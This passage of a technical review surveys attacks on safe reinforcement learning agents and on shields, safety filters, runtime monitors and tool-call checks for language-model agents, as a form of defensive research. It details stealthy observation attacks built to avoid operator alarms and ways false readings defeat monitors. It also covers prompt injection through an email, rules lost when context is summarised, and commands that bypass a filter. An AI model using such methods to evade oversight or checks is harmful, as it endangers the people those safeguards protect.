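An attack is effective if it increases the cost that the constraint limits, and stealthy if it does not reduce the agent's return. Stealth is considered important because operators can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal, whereas a breach of the constraint may give no signal until a collision. Operators also tend to set alarms for poor performance rather than unusually good performance.

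An attacker may therefore want to raise the agent's reward. By step 3, if false observations make the best permitted policy earn more than usual, that policy must be breaking the constraint. For example, the attacker could shift the hospital robot's position estimate so that the robot mistakes the theatre corridor for a permitted one next to it. Deliveries would get faster, and a manager who looked only at delivery times would see an improvement.

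This gives two attacks, which choose the false observation in the same way:

ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | ŝ)

In the maximum-cost attack, Q(s, a) is the estimated future cost of taking action a in the true state s. In the maximum-reward attack, it is the estimated future return. Both attacks are white-box because the attacker needs access to the policy network and these estimates.

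### Six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks each. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for travelling fast and incurs cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its lane. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted zone. They trained agents with five seeds and a cost limit of 5, and ran 50 episodes for each combination of agent and attack. The attacker could change each reading by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table gives return / cost for constrained agents without robustness training.

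| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.16 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

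In Car-Run, where an episode has 200 steps, the cost rose from 0.16 to 184 while the return rose from 561 to 625. The maximum-reward attack was stealthy in four of the six tasks, but it cut the return by a third in Car-Circle and by 83% in Drone-Circle, which an operator would probably notice. Even in Car-Run, an alarm for unusually high returns would easily catch the 64-point rise, because the normal return had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

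Attacks designed to lower the return could make an agent safer. One of them reduced the Car-Run agent's return to 497 and its cost to 0. If a test had recorded only the return, this attack would have seemed harmful and the maximum-reward attack harmless. Random noise of the same size as the attacks pushed agents over the cost limit in four of the six tasks, with an average cost of 17 in Car-Run and 30 in Car-Circle. A faulty sensor might therefore cause harm too.

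The cost per episode can also be misleading when a robot crashes. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that Liu and colleagues had released, and recorded how often episodes ended early. In Drone-Circle, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26, but it also increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. As a result, the total cost per episode fell at the larger values of ε. This may be why Drone-Circle has such low costs in the table, although its return collapsed.

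### Two kinds of limit

The Car-Run agent's normal cost of 0.16 was only 3% of its allowance, so step 4 of the argument does not apply to it. A more likely explanation for its weakness is that it drove just below the speed limit. The return in this task mostly reflects distance covered, and it rose by 11% under attack, so the car was probably only about 11% faster. Yet it was speeding at almost every step. An agent's total cost can be far below its allowance even when the agent is driving just below the speed limit.

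Results for other constrained learning algorithms loosely fit this explanation. In Car-Run, agents with a normal return of 545 had a cost of 168 under the maximum-cost attack. Agents trained with two other algorithms had returns of 530 and 509 and costs of 23 and 27. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer Car-Run episodes. Agents with normal returns of 721 to 794 had no cost up to ε = 0.10 and costs of 29 to 68 at ε = 0.20. The faster standard agent, with a return of 853, had a cost of 257 at ε = 0.20. These agents also differ in how they were trained, so speed may not be the whole explanation. If speed is the main one, a designer could create a margin on purpose by training with a stricter speed limit than the real one, though the agent would drive more slowly.

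### Training under attack

As a defence, Liu and colleagues attacked the agent during training while holding it to the same cost limit. The table shows agents trained under the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Return without attack | Change from standard agent | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 506 | −10% | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 263 | −24% | 3.0 | 13.5 |
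| Ant-Run | 615 | −12% | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 270 | −40% | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 310 | −56% | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 122 | −35% | 1.9 | 9.0 |

The defence reduced the cost under both attacks in every task. In Car-Run it nearly eliminated the cost with a modest loss of return, but in Car-Circle the return fell from 447 to 270. Under the maximum-reward attack, the cost was still above the limit of 5 in five of the six tasks.

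Liu and colleagues proved that a policy which meets the cost limit under the strongest possible cost attack meets it under every attack in the perturbation set. But the maximum-cost attack in the experiment can't have been the strongest, because the Drone-Run agent had a cost of 3.0 under it and 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack. One possible reason is that the maximum-cost attack scores each action as if the agent would not be attacked again. It also relies on learned estimates of cost, which may be inaccurate for an agent that rarely incurs any.

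Some agents stayed safe by doing almost nothing. Liu and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' penalty on changes in behaviour, using their own two attacks to choose the false observations. One drone trained this way had a return of 0.3, compared with 346 for the standard agent, and a cost of 0 under every attack. Two of the ants had similar results. Liu and colleagues suggest that these agents learned from the penalty to behave in rewarding situations as they did in less rewarding ones. They excluded agents with less than 30% of the standard return from the safety ranking, but this cut-off is a matter of judgement, and the Drone-Circle agent in the table above passed it with 44%.

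Adversarial training did worse in the retest by Fan and colleagues. Their attacker cannot access the policy and has only 20 recordings of safe episodes and a simulator of the task. From these it learns a stand-in policy, a model of how the robot moves, and a score that separates safe behaviour from that of a less careful learner. It then computes false observations that push the stand-in towards a bad score, and shows them to the real agent. At ε = 0.10, larger than the values in the original tests, two adversarially trained drones had costs of 108 and 210 in Drone-Run, compared with 66 for the standard drone. In Car-Circle, adversarial training lowered the cost only from 97 to about 66.

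Penalty-trained agents did better in this retest, with costs as low as 0.8 in Car-Circle and 0 in Drone-Run. In the original study they had mostly done worse than adversarially trained agents. Their performance was again lower, with a normal return in Drone-Run of 553 instead of 1,137. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained agent per task and defence, so part of the difference could be chance.

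They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its training limited speeding to 5% of steps, and without an attack it exceeded the speed limit in 4.2%, so this agent did operate close to its allowance. Under attack it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise. Leaving the track reduced the robot's reward but did not count toward its constraint, so the constraint did not cover the worst harm. The attacker altered the processed camera data inside the software, which is harder than putting something in front of the camera.

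### The bound on cost under attack

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the cost that an attack can cause if the policy meets its constraint without one:

V_c(under attack) ≤ κ + 2LεC · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

C is the maximum cost of one step. L measures how sensitive the policy is to its input, so a permitted false observation can change the action probabilities by at most Lε in total variation distance. The risk p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

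Take γ = 0.99, Lε = 0.01, C = 1 and p = 0.1. The policy is then very stable, since no permitted false observation shifts its action probabilities by more than one percentage point. The bound nevertheless adds

2 · 0.01 · (100 + 396) · (0.1 + 99) ≈ 983

to κ. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is uninformative here. With the other values unchanged, Lε would have to be below about 0.0025 for the added amount to drop under 100.

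Keeping away from hazards hardly improves the bound either. With p = 0, the bound still adds 982, because the proof allows for a single wrong action to be followed by the maximum cost at every later step. If a margin below the speed limit protected the slower cars, this bound can't account for that effect.

### Building the attacker into the constraint

Several newer methods require the constraint to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the robust constrained Markov decision process as one in which the agent maximises its worst-case return over a set of possible environments. The agent must also meet each constraint in the environment that is worst for that constraint.

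Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train the policy together with an adversary that picks the environment's dynamics, and prove how fast the training converges. Their proof assumes that for any dynamics the adversary can pick, some policy meets all the constraints by some margin. This assumption would fail if a saboteur could block every route to the ward except the forbidden corridor, because no policy could then both deliver the medicine and obey the rule. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) covers adversaries that influence the environment through their own actions, such as other drivers.

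These methods deal with slippery floors and hostile road users, where the agent still knows the true state. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) handles false observations by training a network to estimate the highest cost that permitted false observations could lead to. It then applies the limit to this estimate instead of the normal cost. The method is designed for attacks that build up over an episode, with the permitted change from one step to the next growing over time.

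Xu and colleagues tested the new defence on four robot tasks with ten seeds. Under an attack of this kind, Liu and colleagues' agents had costs of 25 and 29 in the two tasks with a ball-shaped robot, while the new agents had costs of 3.8 and 1.6. Under the ordinary maximum-cost attack, Liu and colleagues' agents had lower costs than the new agents in all four tasks, including 8.6 against 15.6 in one. Each defence had the lower cost under the attack it was built for, so it is hard to call either more robust in general. Without an attack, the new agents' returns were 7% to 17% below those of standard constrained agents.

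### The missing unconstrained agent

Liu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues compared only robots trained with a constraint. None of them attacked an otherwise identical robot trained for return alone, so their results can't show whether a learned constraint makes an agent easier or harder to attack. Either seems possible, because a constraint can make a robot move more slowly and stay further from hazards, but it can also train the robot to follow a boundary closely using sensor readings that an attacker can falsify.

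Agents without a separate cost limit are vulnerable too. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked an agent that regulates voltages in an electricity network and whose reward penalizes bad voltages. A gradient attack, PGD with 20 steps, raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437 and lowered the reward from −7.1 to −20.0. A one-step attack caused only 3,000 violations but lowered the reward further, to −23.3. The reward can therefore be a poor guide to the number of violations, even when it penalizes them. Chung and Zhang did not test a constrained version of the agent.

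de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, do compare constrained with unconstrained learning, in a system that chooses which of several AI agents should handle a financial task. Without constraints, the system ended up always choosing the same agent, and with them its choices stayed more varied. But this outcome measures how concentrated the choices are, and has little bearing on how a robot behaves when someone falsifies its observations.

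A direct comparison of constrained and unconstrained agents would depend on the measure used. An unconstrained Car-Run agent would presumably speed from the start, because speeding increases its reward. If its cost were 184 with or without an attack, the attack's effectiveness would be zero and the agent would look perfectly robust. The constrained agent, whose cost rises from 0.16 to 184 under attack, would look extremely fragile. Yet both agents would have the same total cost under attack, and the constraint would have prevented speeding only in episodes without an attack.

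## Shields, safety filters and monitors

Shields, safety filters and monitors check the agent while it runs, unlike constraints learned in training. Their guarantees hold whatever action the policy proposes, as long as the model of how the world responds to actions is correct, the current state is read correctly, and a safe action is always available. An attacker has to make one of these conditions fail to cause the harm that the check guards against.

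### How a shield works

To build a shield in the way Pranger and Könighofer describe, a designer first writes a model of the environment: a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. The model can leave out anything that has no bearing on safety, such as which medicines the hospital robot is carrying. The designer also states a safety property, for example that the robot never enters the theatre corridor, and sets a risk limit. A program then computes the risk of every action in every state:

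risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest chance of a breach that any policy could achieve from s′.

Suppose the floor beside the theatre corridor is wet. At full speed, the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the entrance, and from there even the most careful driving ends in the corridor half the time. The risk of ending up in the corridor is 0.1 · 0.5, or 5%. At low speed, the chance of sliding is 2% and the risk is 1%. With a risk limit of 2%, the shield blocks full speed and allows low speed. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky one.

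Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on a grid where slippery tiles lie next to lava. Shielded agents trained with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling in throughout training. The model can also include an opponent, and the program then computes the risk assuming the opponent makes its most damaging moves. In a second test, the shielded agent learned to avoid a patrolling opponent, while the unshielded one did not. That opponent followed a fixed route, so the test was much easier than the worst case the guarantee covers.

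The limit applies to each action separately, which matters if an attacker controls the policy. A normal policy might take a 5% risk occasionally, but a policy under attack could take one at every opportunity. After 20 such actions, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting a risk budget for the whole run. With a budget of 5%, one full-speed pass along the wet floor uses all of it. If the robot gets through safely, the shield allows only risk-free actions from then on.

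### Filters and backup controllers

A table of risks doesn't suit motor commands that can take any value. Safety filters for continuous control often use a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is unsafe. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, which makes the smallest change to the policy's command that keeps h from falling too fast. In symbols, the filter chooses the command u that solves

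minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose a robot must stay 1 metre from a wall, so that h is its distance minus 1, and let α(h) = 0.5h. At 3 metres from the wall it may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 1.5 metres at only 0.25. The filter leaves slower commands alone and reduces faster ones to the limit.

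Reachability filters calculate in advance, for every state, the smallest safety margin that would ever occur under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. They allow a command only if this margin stays non-negative in the next state. The calculation normally divides the state space into a grid, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

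A monitor has to hand control to its backup controller early enough for the backup to prevent a violation. A robot 20 centimetres from the forbidden corridor and moving toward it at full speed has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer brake in time. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls it a common error to confuse safe states with the smaller set of states from which the backup can recover.

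The size of that smaller set determines how much freedom the learned controller has. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the set by switching between several backup controllers. In tests that included a physical robot following a path, the system remained safe when faults were injected. The learned controller in these tests was trained to imitate demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

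| | Guarantee | Model it needs | State reading it needs | Safe action it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The risk of a breach stays within the limit | Possible transitions, usually with probabilities | The matching state in the model | An action within the limit |
| Safety filter | The system stays in the safe set | Equations of motion and the largest disturbances | Position, speed and so on, with any error bounded | A command the motors can carry out |
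| Monitor with backup | The system stays in the safe set | The states from which the backup can recover | Whether the system is still well inside that set | A backup strong enough to take over in time |

### Attacks on the policy alone

Such a guarantee can have a very short proof. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) consider a self-driving car whose learned software proposes actions to a safety layer. They assume that the layer never approves an unsafe action, and that it always has a safe action of its own that leads to a state where it has another. The car executes either an approved action or the layer's own, so its actions are safe regardless of how the learned software arrived at its proposal.

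This contains every attack that reaches only the policy. The hospital robot's beacon shield, for example, keeps the robot out of the theatre corridor even if an attacker feeds the policy false camera images, plants a backdoor in training or replaces the whole network. Tuning the attack against the policy doesn't help, because the guarantee already allows for the worst possible policy. However, the attacker must not be able to alter the shield itself, which is why Nesti and colleagues put their monitor and backup controller, along with the sensor inputs and motor outputs, in an isolated part of the computer.

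The attacker can still make the robot do anything the safety property permits. The robot might deliver to the wrong ward or circle the pharmacy all day, and the shield would not intervene.

### Attacks on the model

Designers usually have to estimate a model's probabilities from data, and an error in these estimates can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a robot has not slipped in any of 100 trials on a certain floor. The simplest estimate of its chance of slipping is 0, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put an interval around each probability and compute the shield for the worst values in the intervals. They proved that if the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety requirement. They set the intervals so that this condition holds with 95% confidence.

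The experiments compared these interval shields with shields built from simple estimates in six small simulated environments, including two versions of Pac-Man, with three seeds each. The number of samples for each state and action ranged from 10 to 20,000, and the required probability of staying safe ranged from 50% to 99%. With small or moderate samples, agents behind the simple shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement. Agents behind the interval shields met it but earned less until there were plenty of samples. In one version of Pac-Man, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, so for a requirement as strict as 99%, the proof is much better evidence of safety than the measured results.

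The intervals cover sampling error and some differences between the model and reality. They don't cover changes an attacker makes after the designer has collected the data, such as oiling the floor, unless the new chance of slipping lies within the old interval. Collecting more data narrows the intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive but also makes later tampering more likely to fall outside them. An attacker could also corrupt the data at the source, for instance with a tampered simulator like the one Rathbun and colleagues used to plant backdoors.

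A shield can instead keep updating its model, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It would eventually adjust to the oiled floor. But the agent has to explore to collect new data, which can conflict with safety. An attacker who can influence the data might also gradually make the shield's model inaccurate.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, proved that a shield can keep an agent out of bad states without knowing any transition probabilities. Its model may contain transitions that never happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. To defeat the shield, an attacker has to cause a transition that the model omits, such as opening a door that the designer assumed would stay locked. However, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad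 state, even if that outcome is very unlikely.

### A false distance reading

The policy and the shield often use the same sensors. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, a translation function turns each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the risks for that state. If an attacker falsifies the observation, the shield applies its rule correctly but to the wrong state, like the camera-based shield in the earlier example. It may even replace a harmless action with the turn into the theatre corridor.

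If the designer knows how wrong a reading can be, a safety margin can restore the guarantee. Suppose the hospital robot approaches an obstacle at speed v. Its brakes take t = 0.2 seconds to engage and then slow it by b = 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is

s(v) = v · t + v² / (2b)

which is 0.7 metres at 1 metre per second. A filter that takes the distance reading at face value starts braking when the reading falls to 0.7 metres. If an attacker has added 0.2 metres to the reading, the true distance at that point is 0.5 metres. The robot covers 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and hits the obstacle at about 0.63 metres per second.

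If the reading can be wrong by at most e, the filter has to start braking when

reading ≤ s(v) + e

| Largest error e | Reading at which a robot at 1 m/s must brake | Top speed at a reading of 2 m | Furthest an attacker can keep it from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.7 m | 1.81 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.9 m | 1.71 m/s | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 1.54 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 1 m | 1.7 m | 1.23 m/s | 2.0 m |
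| 2 m | 2.7 m | 0 m/s | 4.0 m |

The margin slows the robot on every run, including those without an attack. At a reading of 2 metres, the robot loses about 6% of its top speed if e = 0.2 metres and has to stand still if e = 2 metres.

The last column shows what an attacker can do by making distances look shorter. The robot stops when the reading equals e, so the true distance can be as much as 2e. If a nurse can reach the robot's tray only when it is within 0.5 metres of the counter, a margin of 0.2 metres still allows deliveries under attack, but a margin of 0.5 metres lets the attacker prevent them. If the attacker can change the reading by more than e, the filter no longer guarantees anything.

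### A filter for attacked images

For a camera, e is hard to determine because a slight change to the image can cause a large error in the estimated position. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate the possible error at every step, in four stages:

1. They assume that the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε.
2. A verification program computes proved limits on the position estimate that the neural network could have produced from the unaltered image.
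3. They widen these limits by the network's normal error, which they assume is bounded and known.
4. A reachability filter checks the policy's command against every state within the limits. If the command could be unsafe for any of them, the filter substitutes the command with the best worst-case result.

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from small camera images. With ε = 0.021, an attack steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the aircraft with the filter stayed on it. They also simulated 100,000 other trajectories consistent with the same altered images, and all stayed on the runway. The calculations took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

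In a second, more direct test of a corrupted sensor, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from measured distances to four landmarks, and the attacker altered the measurements. A standard reachability filter, which treats the estimate as exact, failed to keep the vehicle in the safe area, while GUARDIAN kept all the trajectories inside. GUARDIAN was also more cautious where the landmarks gave poorer information. Some rival filters use the same margin everywhere, which makes them unnecessarily cautious where an attack can do little.

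The controllers in these tests were simple tracking rules with no reinforcement learning. The proof doesn't depend on this, but it requires a single control input (or a system that splits into such parts) and a limited attack. Part of the condition on the attack has to be checked at every step. The reachability calculation also restricts the method to systems with few state variables.

### When a monitor can still decide

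Al-Eryani considers an attacker who can send any value, with no limit ε, but only on some of the measurement channels. In the mobile phone network studied, a learned controller shifts load between cells. A monitor hands control to a backup if a cell comes close to overload. Some of its measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base stations.

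If two sensors measure a hospital robot's distance from a wall and one reads 1 metre while the other reads 5, the monitor can't determine which is false. If there are three sensors and an attacker controls at most one, any two that agree are right. To tolerate q false readings, the robot needs at least 2q + 1 sensors.

Al-Eryani proves a general version for systems whose channels measure different things. With noiseless measurements, a monitor can keep the system safe without needless interruptions if and only if the remaining channels determine the state after any 2q are removed. When this condition fails, a safe situation and an unsafe one produce exactly the same measurements, so a better detector or more computing power can't help. The proof that the condition is necessary constructs an attack, and it assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the hidden unsafe state.

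In a simulated network of six cells with two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. With a third counter, it could tolerate corruption of all six phone-based channels, because three counters were enough to determine the whole state without the phones. Two trusted counters next to each other worked better than two far apart, although Al-Eryani warns that this may not hold in other networks.

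A monitor below the threshold can still guarantee safety by handing control to a backup whenever any situation consistent with the measurements would be dangerous. In one simulated attack, a monitor that relied on a single plausible estimate never intervened, and the load reached 52.9 on a scale where 1 is the safety limit. The cautious monitor handed over control at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. An attacker can exploit this caution by repeatedly pushing the system towards the trigger, which keeps the backup in control. This reduces performance but does not cause an overload.

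These results come from a simplified linear model of the network in which the attacker controls a fixed set of channels and knows the system exactly. When the attacker's knowledge was off by 1%, the false readings became detectable in 92% of trials. The defender needs an accurate model too. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data with an error of only about 0.1%, the standard calculation gave the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate as three instead of one.

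### False objects in front of a car

Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design in which the safety layer has its own detector. The detector uses laser-based distance sensing (LiDAR) and a classical algorithm instead of a neural network. Its designers can prove which obstacles it will detect at which distance, and this gives a maximum safe speed. The proof covers errors in the learned software, but not attacks that mislead the LiDAR scanner.

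Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car with rule-based emergency braking and cruise control, and altered its list of detected objects to imitate the effects of known attacks. The controllers followed their rules correctly throughout, and there were no collisions in motorway driving with accurate data. But when the vehicle ahead temporarily vanished from the data, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. False obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average.

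Simple changes to the controllers helped. Slowing down when the data became unstable reduced collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Waiting for an obstacle to appear in several consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. But waiting also delays the response to real obstacles, which in the braking example would increase t and therefore the stopping distance.

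### When no safe action is left

A monitor can read the state correctly and still fail if the backup is too weak. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who created real extra traffic in one cell, so all the measurements were accurate. The system stayed safe with up to 2 extra sessions per period but became unsafe at 5, even though the monitor correctly handed control to the backup. A crowd could cause a similar failure in the hospital robot by pushing it towards the corridor harder than its motors can resist.

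Stopping is a common backup action, but it isn't always safe. A drone can't stop its rotors in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. Stopping also means that every false alarm halts the system. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer send the violated limits back to the learned software, which then proposes another action. The layer checks the new proposal and uses its own safe action only if the proposal also fails. The guarantee stays the same, since the car still executes only checked actions.

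### Removing the shield after training

Carr, Junges and colleagues studied agents that can't observe the whole state, such as a robot that sees only nearby parts of a grid. Their shield keeps a list of all the states that fit the history of actions and observations. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid bad states from every state on the list. The list is reliable only if the observations are correct, because a false observation can remove the true state from it.

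The researchers trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Some agents had a shield for only the first 1,000 episodes. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
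|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Switching the shield off suddenly probably gave poor results because the shield had blocked all dangerous actions, so the agent had never learned to avoid them itself. During a gradual phase-out, the agent occasionally takes such an action and receives the penalty, while the shield still blocks most others.

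The phased-out shield led to only 5 violations, which seems almost as good as a permanent shield, but nobody attacked these agents. Once the shield is gone, safety depends entirely on the policy, as it does with a constraint learned in training. Training with a shield can also make it much easier to learn from rare rewards. In one maze, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps, while one choosing at random among the shield's permitted actions reached the goal after about 47.

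Such shields take a lot of computation to build in large environments. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds the shield in parts, which makes it possible to protect agents in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

### The case for and against external enforcement

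The main argument for an external check is that it doesn't require proving anything about the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible, and that a safety layer should instead limit what the learned controller may do. Developers can then retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. An external check also avoids the race seen in Go, where each improved KataGo network faced a new attack. A policy certificate, by comparison, applies to only one policy and often becomes uninformative as the attack gets stronger.

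The main argument against shields is that their guarantee depends on the sensors and the model being accurate. Shields can still be worthwhile when accuracy is achievable. A hospital can install beacons, add a third distance sensor or measure how slippery its floors are, and each of these is easier than making a large neural network resist every possible image. Shields are less useful when safety depends on something that only a learned system can recognise, such as whether a person on the floor needs help. The check then needs its own neural network, which an attacker may be able to fool in the same way as the policy.

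Safety layers normally avoid using the output of learned software, but this makes them brake more often than necessary, which also gives designers a reason to connect the two systems again. Bansal and colleagues propose letting the safety layer use the learned lane detector, so that the car needn't brake for objects outside its lane. They give conditions under which this preserves the guarantee, based on how faults spread from one software component to another. Their example of two independent components is a lane detector and an obstacle detector that use the same sensor data. These may be independent enough for ordinary software faults, but an attacker who corrupts the shared data could cause errors in both at once.

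## Permission checks and rules around language-model agents

An office computer is too complex to model in the way a robot's shield requires, so designers of language-model agents usually check each tool call as the agent makes it.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a language-model assistant to email the week's order to a supplier. While looking up the order, the assistant reads an email in which an attacker asks for the patient list.

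Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe a sequence of checks for robots, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe one for software tools. A system that combined the two would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes a call, which names a tool, a recipient and an attachment. Nothing has left the computer yet.
2. A permission check compares the call with what the task needs. The pharmacist's request covers the order file and one email, so the software refuses a call that opens the patient list.
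3. A rule check looks at the circumstances of a call that the permissions allow. One rule might forbid sending files to an address that came from an incoming email. The check can allow the call, deny it, pass it to a person or change it, for example by lowering the speed of a robot arm.
4. If the call is risky enough, a person approves or refuses it.
5. The tool runs. On a robot, a monitor keeps watching, because someone may walk into the work area after the check.
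6. The software logs the proposal, each decision and the outcome.

ActGov turns each tool call into a short list of facts, each with a fixed set of possible values. Some facts come straight from the system, such as which tool the agent is calling. Others, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email, require a language model to read the text. Fixed rules then use these facts to determine how the call is handled. Before deployment, a program searches for any combination of facts that would make the rules violate a stated security requirement. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every combination.

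This proof does not establish that the recorded facts are correct. If the language model wrongly records that the pharmacist supplied the attacker's address, the rules may allow the email. A shield that receives false sensor readings fails in the same way.

### Enforced rules and written rules

A hospital can enforce the rule "never email files outside the hospital network" with separate software that blocks such emails, or it can write the rule in the agent's instructions.

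If a rule is only written in the text the model reads, an attacker has to get the model to disregard it or wait until it is no longer in that text. If separate software enforces the rule, a persuaded model can only propose an action. The attacker must also find a harmful action that the rules allow, get a false fact into the rule check, or reach the tool by a route that avoids the check.

ActGov's design assumes that agents have no route around its checks, and Qin and colleagues' proof that no request bypasses their own checks rests on the same assumption. This assumption can fail in practice. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* reports that when its tool-call filter was connected to another company's agent software, some commands ran on the host computer without passing through the filter, so the researchers had to switch that software to a different mode.

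### Rules that disappear from the conversation

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces older text with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether written rules survive this summarizing. Each of the nine tasks starts with a rule, continues with routine work and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program then checks whether the agent's final tool call has the forbidden effect. Chen used seven ready-made models and did no reinforcement learning.

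| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in full view | 0% |
| Older text summarised | 30% |
| Rule put back after the summary | 0% |

When nobody was attacking, the model always followed the written rules it could see. To test whether leaving a rule out of a summary caused violations, Chen gave one model two versions of the same summary. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary included it. It also obeyed the rule throughout a long conversation without a summary, so length alone did not cause the violations.

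The effect of summarising depends heavily on where the operator puts the rule. Summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software kept intact. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in the agent's stored memory.

An attacker who controls only some of the text the agent reads can also cause violations. Two fixed attacks led to violation rates of 26% and 28%, no higher than with ordinary summarising. But when Chen searched for the most effective attack on each of three models, the rates reached 65%, 85% and 100% on five of the tasks.

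Restoring the rule adds only about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) each time, and agents with this protection still completed 99% of permitted actions. Violations stayed at 0% under the two fixed attacks. In a separate stress test, one attack raised violations to 17%, and a clearer label on the rule reduced this only to 10%. These violations occurred even though the rule was in the model's input. Chen concludes that a full solution needs a way for the operator to exercise authority outside the model's input text.

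### Warnings that do not stop the agent

A system may also recognise an attack and carry on. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) studied agents that write a plan, review it with the same model and revise it. The attacker inserts a harmful step into the plan and puts it back after every revision. This attack requires much more access than sending an email.

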